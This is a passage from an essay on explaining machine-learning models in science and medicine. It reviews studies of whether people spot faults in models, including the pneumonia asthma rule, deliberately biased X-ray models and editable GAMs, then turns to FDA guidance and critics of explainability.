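Another way to check whether people have learned something from a model is to test them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They wanted to find ideas that human players lacked in AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself.

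For a given position, AlphaZero explores many possible sequences of moves. The researchers took the sequence it preferred and a worse one, and recorded the activity in one layer of its network after each move. These records are lists of numbers, z⁺ for the preferred sequence and z⁻ for the other. They then searched for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that scored the preferred sequence at least as high at every step:

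minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

Each solution is a candidate "concept", something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternative. The researchers kept a candidate only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions. They also dropped any candidate that they could describe as well with patterns from human games as with patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

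Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. The largest individual gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

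The study's main weakness is that no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing any of AlphaZero's games might have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players this good are less easily influenced. They did include this control when they taught the weaker network, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept.

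The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as understanding. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that in the final test grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, so if they did learn them, they learned them from examples. The researchers describe the concepts only tentatively, for example as plans that combine small tactical threats with long-term improvements in piece placement.

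### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Biologists have begun to look inside large models in a similar way. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the company's work on Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model that the firm Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in the blood, and Goodfire wanted to know how it did so.

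Goodfire used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Nine components accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Goodfire had expected the chemical marks to matter most, because earlier research had linked them to Alzheimer's.

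The idea was tested with a logistic regression that used only measures of fragment length. Trained on data from 81 people, the model had an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. A similar model that used only the chemical marks scored 0.55, barely better than chance. The model that combined fragment length with the older measures scored 0.84 for Alzheimer's and 0.51 for Parkinson's disease, so it was probably not detecting brain disease in general.

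These results are uncertain because the test set had only 25 patients. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.56 to 0.95 for the 0.78 and 0.29 to 0.79 for the 0.55, overlap heavily. Goodfire, which sells this kind of analysis, says that fragment length may reflect the disease or some difference in how researchers collected the data. The result justifies a larger study.

Models of single cells have been less informative. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. Between 29% and 59% of the components it found in them matched entries in databases of known biology, but the components contained little information about which genes control which. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation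 Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off components in the same two models and traced the effects. The direction of the effect matched experiments that silenced genes in real cells 56.4% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The models had mostly learned which genes tend to be active together.

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) concludes that, in general, these methods interpret the model rather than the world. If Geneformer learned only correlations, even a perfect account of it would describe only correlations.

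### Different accounts of the same data

Often, several models fit the same data about equally well and give different accounts of it. Suppose that two air pollutants always rise and fall together, so that the level of sulphur dioxide (S) is exactly half the level of nitrogen dioxide (N). Then these three formulas for the logarithm of the number of asthma attacks, leaving out a constant, make identical predictions:

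- 0.2N
- 0.1N + 0.2S
- 0.3N − 0.2S

Sulphur dioxide has no effect on attacks in the first formula, causes them in the second, and prevents them in the third. No test set from the same city can distinguish the formulas. But if the city removes one unit of sulphur dioxide and leaves nitrogen dioxide unchanged, the first formula predicts no change in attacks, the second an 18% fall, and the third a 22% rise.

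Something like this may have happened in Virginia, though real pollutants are not so perfectly matched. In *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors*, Colen, Werner and colleagues (2026) predicted children's daily visits for asthma in 42 postal areas from pollution, weather and neighbourhood conditions. They compared a simple regression, a "sparse" model that adds a limited number of squares and products of features, and a neural network. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in visits that a model accounts for. The last two columns show how visits change when a pollutant rises from a fairly low to a fairly high level, with a figure below 1 meaning fewer visits.

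| Model | R² | Nitrogen dioxide | Sulphur dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 0.27 | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| Sparse model | 0.40 | 1.27 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 1.49 | 0.83 |

All three models link nitrogen dioxide to more asthma. In two of them, sulphur dioxide looks protective, which contradicts earlier research, and in the sparse model it has almost no effect. This is more worrying because the neural network, by far the most accurate model, had the least believable result for sulphur dioxide, so choosing the most accurate model would not have helped.

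Colen and colleagues suggest that the sparse model attributed the spurious effect to interactions between features, and say it is unclear why the effect returned in the neural network. The area had only three air monitors. They note that better-off neighbourhoods tend to be near the coast, where ships may emit sulphur dioxide, so the pollutant may partly be a proxy for advantages that the neighbourhood score misses.

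The hospital data show more clearly how equally accurate models can disagree. Lengerich and colleagues found that their additive models, built from decision trees, predicted about as well as neural networks. But they say smoother models, including neural networks, miss the sudden jumps in risk. A researcher who had trained only a neural network would have predicted about as well but would have had no reason to ask about round numbers.

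Agreement between models is not proof either. All three Virginia models could be wrong about nitrogen dioxide in the same way, because they learned from the same records. Lengerich and colleagues report that asthma is associated with 20% lower odds of death in the pneumonia data whatever type of model they use, but this is not evidence that asthma protects patients.

### What a checked proof leaves unexplained

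Mathematics can test whether explanations still matter when a result is known to be correct. In 2026, AI systems found proofs for problems that had been open for decades, and computers checked some of the proofs. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, but they can then know the theorem is true without understanding its proof.

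A much simpler theorem shows what an explanation can add to a proof. The first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A checker would accept this proof: the claim is true for n = 1, and if it is true for n, then adding the next odd number gives n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², so it is true for n + 1. A reader can follow each step and still feel that the result is a coincidence.

To make a square of n by n dots one dot wider and taller, you add a row of n, a column of n and one dot in the corner, which is 2n + 1 dots. This shows where the odd numbers come from, and it suggests trying the same thing with a cube. A cube needs 3n² + 3n + 1 more dots to grow by one, so 1, 7, 19 and 37 should add up to 4³, or 64, and they do.

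The picture led to a second theorem, though it did not make the first more certain. An explanation of a long AI proof could be useful in the same way, by showing which assumptions matter and whether the main idea would work on related problems. One could test such an explanation much as Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters, by checking whether it helps mathematicians solve problems they couldn't solve before.

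The proof also differs from a neural network in that every step can be read, yet a mathematician who reads them all may still not see why the theorem holds. Being able to inspect something is therefore not enough to understand it, which is a reason for caution about the claim that a readable model needs no further explanation.

### When a prediction is enough

Many scientists would say they can do without this understanding. A biologist who needs the shape of a protein to plan an experiment can use a predicted shape, and the experiment may well reveal whether it was wrong. Chess players have mostly used strong programs to evaluate positions, without learning any new concepts. If the Alzheimer's test did well in large trials, doctors could use it before anyone knew why it works, as they did with aspirin. Anyone can also score a prediction, whereas people may believe a satisfying story about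 a mechanism for years because nobody has found a way to test it.

*Critical assessment in the age of AI*, a paper on computational biology, accepts part of this, saying that people have tolerated opaque models of language and images as they became more confident in judging how well the models perform. But it argues that biologists often want the mechanism itself, and that an explanation can give them better grounds for believing that a model will work on new data. Ludwig and Mullainathan similarly argue that a pattern in one dataset is rarely useful until someone applies it elsewhere, and that people can generalise only what they understand. This argument is less convincing where researchers can test the model in the new setting.

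The case for prediction alone is strong as long as scientists use the model under the conditions that produced its data, but it fails when they want to change those conditions. A city can use any of the three asthma formulas to predict how many children will need treatment tomorrow, but to decide whether to clean up sulphur dioxide, it has to know which formula is right. An explanation can show that the formulas differ on sulphur dioxide, and so which experiment or natural change would be worth studying, but it can't establish which one is right.

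Researchers can sometimes get an explanation without accepting worse predictions. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a large network that predicted how neurons in a visual area of the macaque brain respond to images, then found much smaller networks that still predicted the responses of single neurons well. One of these small networks modelled a neuron that responds to dots. By examining this network, they formed a hypothesis about how the brain detects dots, which experiments on real neurons can test.

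## Whether people find the fault when shown the model

Misreading a model may waste a scientist's experiment or, if a doctor misses a dangerous fault, harm patients. Premises 3 to 5 of the argument from incompleteness require a truthful explanation, a reader who recognises the fault and someone able to fix it. In the asthma story the doctors recognised the fault, but that is a single case. Several research groups have since shown people models with known faults to see whether they notice the faults, and the results are mostly discouraging.

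### Faults that nobody has mentioned

The snow behind the wolves is easy to see once a map highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained neural networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a misleading clue in the training images of some networks. One clue was a hospital's tag, which they put on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. The others were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

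To confirm that a network had learned the clue, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class that went with the clue, and sound if it switched fewer than 10%. They then tried three kinds of explanation:

- saliency maps;
- concept scores, which measure how much a network relies on a concept that the user names;
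- lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When an image contained the tag, the maps of a faulty network highlighted it. But the maps often highlighted the tag even when the network did not rely on it, so a developer could reject a sound network by mistake. Concept scores gave fewer false alarms, but they can reveal reliance on a tag only if the user thinks to test for tags. Neither method reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

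A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps that faulty and sound networks produced for such images, scoring their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. For the hand X-rays, three of the four mapping methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 and the fourth scored 0.75. The researchers conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault. That seems a little strong, since they count scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, which means most of the maps did change. But a developer has only one network and can't see what its maps would look like without the fault.

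The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model that recognises dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants got a warning about possible misleading clues. These are the median answers:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
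|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, each kind of explanation lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop. The explanations raised some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw the influential training images were just as doubtful about the sound model. The study covers only image networks, and participants had little reason to care whether a dog-breed model was good.

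*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. But it evaluates the explanation methods themselves, and a person may still miss a difference that a calculation can detect.

### A formula in full view

An interpretable model is its own explanation, so it avoids the problem of misleading maps. An experiment with one therefore mainly tests the person reading it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, with 3,800 laypeople in total.

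Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The formula did well on ordinary apartments. But the last apartment in the test was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so the bathrooms added $1.05 million and the predicted price was too high. If seeing the weights helps people catch mistakes, those who saw them should have moved further from this prediction than those who didn't.

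In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its bad prediction than those who saw a black box. People who saw the two-feature formula were better than the others at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it, but they were no more inclined to follow it when it was right. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

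This is probably because the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them seeing the weights did almost no harm.

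These experiments are a hard test for readable models. The participants were not experts, and in at least the first three experiments they got a flat payment, so they gained nothing by being careful. The fault was also difficult to see because no single weight was wrong. The formula lacked a term for having too many bathrooms for the number of bedrooms, and a reader had to notice its absence. The asthma pattern was easier to spot because it was one term with the wrong sign.

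Experts can misread a model too. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two explanation tools, one of which displays a GAM's curves. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and sometimes misused them, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. This is a particular problem for the GA2M, whose main advantage is that people can read its graphs.

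### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised trial that is the closest experiment to the asthma case. In an online survey, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including the patients' symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

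Each clinician assessed two patients without help and then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from one that the researchers had biased on purpose. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

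Without any model, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models did far more harm than the accurate one did good, and the heatmaps didn't prevent it. With a biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have made clinicians do slightly worse, or they may have undone more than half of the damage. The trial is good evidence that the heatmaps were not an adequate safeguard, but weaker evidence that they had no effect.

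The damage came mainly from a loss of *specificity*, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. In an interview published in The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the team had deliberately made the explanations obvious, with the model focusing entirely on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. The researchers had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model.

A fault that is obvious to a machine learning researcher may not be obvious to a clinician. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's prediction, but not how they influenced it. To find the fault, a clinician had to see that the bright patch was on bone, guess that the network was using bone density to estimate age, and realise that it was predicting pneumonia because the patient was old. Each clinician saw only three patients with biased predictions, so they had few examples from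 which to work out a pattern.

The doctors in the pneumonia project had an easier task, because the team asked them directly about a rule stated in words. Jabbour's clinicians were diagnosing a patient, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. The trial is therefore strong evidence against relying on explanations of single predictions to protect patients during care. It is much weaker evidence on whether a doctor who inspects a whole model will find its faults. To test that more closely, researchers could give doctors the graphs of a GA2M, some of them deliberately reversed, and count how many of the reversed graphs they find.

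The trial has other limits. It was a web survey, so participants could not examine the patient or order another test, as a clinician on a hospital ward can. They were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and more experienced clinicians might trust a model less.

Other evidence from medical imaging fits these results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with saliency maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The study measured whether maps improve ordinary diagnosis, not whether they reveal a faulty model. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk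 of bias. In one of the eight, people preferred counterfactual explanations to two other kinds and felt they understood them better. However, the participants were not medical experts, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that hides a fault.

### Language models as inspectors

A doctor can read the 56 graphs of the pneumonia model, but not the 4,000 or more terms of the hospital readmission model. If people overlook faults because there is too much to read, a language model might do some of the reading, as Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues proposed in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023). Their method gives a language model the graphs of a GAM separately, so the whole GAM doesn't have to fit into its input at once. The language model then points out patterns that contradict what it learned in training, and suggests causes and repairs.

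This is a promising use of readable models, because a language model can apply broad medical knowledge to every graph, however many there are. But the asthma pattern is a poor test, because researchers have described it so often that a language model that flags it may only be repeating its training data. A fairer test would reverse some curves in an unfamiliar dataset, count how many of them the language model finds and how many sound curves it wrongly flags, and compare its results with those of doctors on the same graphs.

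A language model can also suggest a convincing cause, such as intensive care as the explanation for the asthma pattern, without any evidence for it. Someone with access to the hospital's records would still have to check it.

### Editing the asthma term

Premise 5 requires that people can do something about a fault once they have found it. *Interpretability, Then What?* describes GAM Changer, a program for editing the curves of a GAM on screen. Users can drag part of a curve up or down, smooth out a jump, make a section rise steadily or set it to zero. The program shows how each edit changes the model's accuracy, overall and for the patients affected by the edit. It also keeps a history of edits, so others can see who made each change and why, and can undo it.

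The developers and a physician used GAM Changer on a model of the 14,199 pneumonia patients. They set the asthma term to zero, which gives asthmatics the same risk as average patients with the same other features. They call this edit conservative, since asthmatics might deserve a higher score, and say further experiments are needed. They also raised the risk for patients over 100 to match slightly younger patients, and smoothed out the jump at age 86.

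The edit for patients over 100 lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Of the 28 affected patients in the sample, two were survivors whom the original model had classified correctly but for whom the edited model wrongly predicted death. GAM Changer also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, which a user might otherwise have missed.

An editor can tell from the accuracy figures if they have ruined a model by accident, but not whether a repair is right. The asthma pattern holds for the patients in the sample, so a good repair should make the predictions for them slightly less accurate. The developers accept that the proper test is how an edited model performs in use. They planned to study this with a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis.

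In their other evaluation, seven data scientists who already worked with GAMs tried the program on a loan model. All seven gave the program the top rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about what to fix in the model. It predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one because they thought a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. Another wouldn't change it without asking a finance expert.

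So recognising a fault is partly a matter of judgement, even when everyone is looking at the same curve. Two of the data scientists said they had to remove odd patterns at work because lenders must give reasons to applicants they refuse. Such edits make the reasons easier to accept but don't necessarily make the model fairer or more accurate. One participant worried that an editor could add any relationship they liked.

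### Why a deleted term can leave the pattern behind

Setting the asthma term to zero removes only asthma's direct effect on the prediction. If other features carry part of the same signal, their terms will still lower the predicted risk.

Suppose that asthma and wheezing always occur together in the data, and that patients who have both die less often, by half a point of log odds. Nothing in the data shows which of the two features deserves the credit. The training method takes small steps on each feature in turn, so it would probably split the half point about equally. The table shows what happens to the feverish 86-year-old from the earlier example, whose risk is 30% without either term:

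| | Asthma term | Wheezing term | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.25 | −0.25 | 21% |
| Asthma term set to zero after training | 0 | −0.25 | 25% |
| Asthma removed from the data before training | None | −0.50 | 21% |
| Both terms set to zero after training | 0 | 0 | 30% |

The usual repair removes only about half of the error. Removing asthma before training removes none of it, because the wheezing term then absorbs the whole effect. This supports Caruana's advice to keep the feature in training and edit it afterwards. Real features overlap less than these two. Some patients wheeze without having asthma, which makes the two effects easier to separate, so the asthma term will usually absorb more of the pattern.

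The 2015 model also learned that chronic lung disease lowers risk, which is more worrying. If someone deleted the asthma term, the model would still predict a lower risk for a patient whose record lists both diseases, because of the lung disease. Any pair term that includes asthma would also need editing.

Deleting every related term isn't safe either, because wheezing may be a real sign of danger in some patients, and setting its term to zero discards that information. GAM Changer helps to some extent by listing the features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else, so an editor could see that asthmatics wheeze more often. But the list doesn't show how much of the asthma pattern the wheezing term has absorbed. A simple way to check for any remaining pattern is to compare the edited model's total predictions for asthmatics with those for similar patients without asthma.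 If the predicted risk is still lower for asthmatics, some of the pattern remains.

### The FDA's independent-review test

Whether clinicians can find a model's faults also matters in US law. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not oversee it as one. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
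2. It works with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued earlier that month. It recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the software's inputs, describing in plain language how they built and validated it, and telling the user about missing or unexpected patient data. These recommendations are not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

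One of the FDA's examples is software that uses the radiologist's report and other records to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it fails the fourth criterion because doctors can't tell which information it takes from the records, whether the training data resemble their own patients, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

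The guidance takes account of some problems the experiments found. It discusses *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and tells developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first. It also says that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA had previously put this limit under the third criterion and still hasn't explained when a decision counts as urgent.

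Because Jabbour's models analyse X-rays, they would not qualify for the exemption however good their explanations were. A pneumonia risk score is more likely to qualify, since it could use laboratory results and a radiologist's written findings. It might still not qualify if the FDA considers the decision to admit someone with pneumonia urgent.

If such a score did qualify, the doctor's review would replace the FDA's. That relies heavily on premise 4. A developer could disclose that the model uses asthma and that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and this would count in favour of the exemption whether or not any doctor saw the danger. The FDA's recommendations do cover much more than a heatmap, and none of the experiments tested clinicians who had a full account of a model's data and validation. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis for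 a recommendation. A test that included a deliberately faulty model, as Jabbour's trial did, would be more informative than asking doctors whether they found the explanation clear.

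## Whether something other than explanation would do

People often miss faults that an explanation shows them, so it matters whether they could deal with those faults another way. According to premise 2 of the argument from incompleteness, they can't, because nobody can add what the objective omits or test for it beforehand. Critics of explanation mostly attack this premise.

### Judging a model as doctors judge a drug

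The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge a model by whether it works, a view that Grote (2023) calls *reliabilism* in *The Allure of Simplicity*. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people know the causes at work. Doctors often don't know the causes, as the history of aspirin shows, so London trusts the result of a trial more than any account of the mechanism.

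Doctors have also relied on false explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. London adds that doctors can't fully explain their own judgements either. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because when a simpler model is less accurate, some diseases go undiagnosed.

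McCoy and colleagues make a similar case, pointing out that worries about opaque models apply equally to many well-validated treatments. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explainability methods are unlikely to give doctors what they want from an explanation when making a decision about an individual patient.

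London argues that the model in the asthma case was right about patients who receive standard care, and that a hospital could even have used it to find groups who need more care. The mistake would have been to use it for a decision without validating it for that purpose. London wants regulators to approve models for specific tasks after trials that compare the models with current practice, much as they approve drugs for specific conditions.

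### What a trial of the pneumonia model might have cost

A trial would probably have caught the asthma fault, but patients would have paid for the discovery. In the earlier invented example, a tenth of patients have asthma, and 5% of asthmatics die in hospital but 25% die at home. Suppose that half the patients in a trial get usual care, and that a model decides for the other half and sends all the asthmatics home. The overall death rates are 10.4% and 12.4%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs about

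7.84 × (0.104 × 0.896 + 0.124 × 0.876) / 0.02² ≈ 3,960 patients

where 7.84 comes from the chosen error rates. The model would send about 400 asthmatics home, and about 80 of them would die who would have lived in hospital.

The researchers could do much better by also running the model on the usual-care patients, without acting on its output, and comparing deaths only among those it would send home. They would need about 46 such patients in each half, and about nine people would die as a result. This method would work even if nobody suspected that asthma was a problem.

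The error would be harder to detect in a real model with 46 features. Asthmatics might be only a tenth of the patients it sent home, and if the others did as well at home as in hospital, the death rate among all those sent home might rise from 1% to 3%. Detecting this rise would take a trial with about 760 low-risk patients in each half, and about 15 more patients would die as a result.

Doctors in a real trial could also overrule the model, and they would probably admit the asthmatics anyway. That would protect the patients, but the trial would show only that the model is safe with doctors who ignore its advice about asthma. It might not be safe with doctors who have come to rely on it.

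In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the choice between trials and explanations a "false dichotomy". They agree that an explanation is no substitute for evidence that a model works. But trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those doctors see in practice. Developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before enrolling anyone in a trial. The Pittsburgh team did something like this when it read the asthma rule and recognized the danger before any patient was harmed.

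London could reply that plausibility misled the breast surgeons. A developer who screens models this way will favour those that match what doctors already believe. This is a fair worry, but the two possible mistakes differ in how much harm they do. A model that wrongly passes the screening still has to pass the trial, while wrongly discarding a model usually means settling for a somewhat less accurate one.

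The better reply is that the team did not need to read the model to know that its objective was mismatched, since its data covered only hospital patients. So premise 2 is false about the mismatch itself. But the team couldn't tell from the database which patients the mismatch would harm, and the asthma rule gave them an answer. Ratti and Graves, in *Explainable machine learning practices*, respond to London by examining a different black box, the practices of the people who build the models. In the pneumonia case, knowing how the researchers chose the patients was at least as useful as knowing what the model had learned.

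### Predicting the risk under each treatment

The team could also have tried to answer the right question. The hospital needed to know how much each patient would gain from admission:

benefit of admission = risk of death if treated at home − risk of death if treated in hospital

In the invented example, the benefit is 20 percentage points for asthmatics and 2 for everyone else, so a hospital that sent home the patients with the least to gain would keep the asthmatics.

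To estimate both risks, a developer needs records of similar patients who received each treatment. The difficulty is that doctors choose who goes home. Suppose that the records of asthmatics with pneumonia looked like this (all the numbers are invented):

| | Treated at home | Died | Treated in hospital | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pneumonia | 100 | 2 (2%) | 300 | 3 (1%) |
| Severe pneumonia | 5 | 2 (40%) | 700 | 56 (8%) |
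| All | 105 | 4 (3.8%) | 1,000 | 59 (5.9%) |

Hospital care is better for both mild and severe cases, but the totals make home look safer because doctors sent almost no severely ill patients home. A model that predicts the risk under each treatment without using severity would also make home look safer. A model that includes severity can estimate that about 26% of all 1,105 patients would have died if treated at home, and 5.5% if treated in hospital.

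So someone must know beforehand that severity affected the doctors' choices, and the hospital must have recorded it. Even then, the estimate for severe cases treated at home is based on only five patients. The database of 14,199 patients included nobody treated at home, so no method could have produced this estimate from it without outside assumptions.

### Choosing another outcome or adding a constraint

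Obermeyer and colleagues had health records as well as costs, so they could use a better label, which removed much of the bias in the algorithm they studied. The pneumonia team could not observe the ideal label, whether a patient would have died at home. In its second dataset it used a broader label, "dire outcome", which included some admissions to intensive care. If hospitals send asthmatics straight to intensive care, a label that counts those admissions could make asthma look dangerous instead of protective. But the label would partly reflect doctors' habits, so a group that doctors sent to intensive care without good reason would look dangerous too. To choose such a label, someone must already realise that patients who survive in hospital may have needed a great deal of care.

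A third option is to forbid the pattern. The developer trains the model to minimise its error subject to a constraint:

predicted risk with asthma ≥ predicted risk without asthma, all other features being equal

Developers can impose such constraints on many black boxes, so nobody has to be able to interpret the model. But if the data would give asthma a negative weight in a logistic regression, the constraint only raises that weight to zero. The other weights then take the values they would have had if asthma had never been in the data, so related features such as wheezing absorb the pattern, and the developer would have to constrain those as well.

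Constraints are still a serious challenge to premise 2. The team could have gone through the 46 features with a doctor and asked whether each should raise or lower the risk. Even if the doctor suspected no fault, the answers would probably have covered asthma and chronic lung disease. They would not have revealed that the database stored missing heart rates as zero, or that risk jumps at 86, because nobody would have thought to ask about either. A constraint also removes a clue, since a team that had ruled out the asthma pattern in advance would have had less reason to ask the doctors about it.

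### Pursuing the real aims directly

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects more generally that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or an end to discrimination. On this view, talk of a "black box problem" treats one possible solution as the problem and distracts from other solutions. Krishnan also argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical definition captures it.

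Krishnan distinguishes the causes of an output from its justification, according to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of *Against Interpretability*. Someone who asks a person to defend an answer doesn't want to hear which neurons fired. Similarly, a complete account of how a network reached a refusal might give no reason to think the refusal was right.

The evidence on lending supports Krishnan. Blattner and colleagues reduced the gap between groups by searching for fairer models, but deleting the features that explanations had identified barely helped. Ploug and Holm (2025) also lend critics some support, arguing in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

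People can pursue an aim directly, however, only if they can say what it is. A lender can measure approval rates once it has decided to care about them, but Doshi-Velez and Kim were concerned with harms that nobody has listed. Krishnan's proposal also fits refused applicants poorly. They may want reasons so that they can correct an error, and a lender could perhaps arrange that in another way. But on Vredenburgh's account they also need to know the rules to plan their lives, and it's hard to see what could replace an explanation for that purpose. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept, and its value does seem to depend on the use.

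### Readable models or explained black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She points out that if a post-hoc explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

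An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula, to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS never used race.

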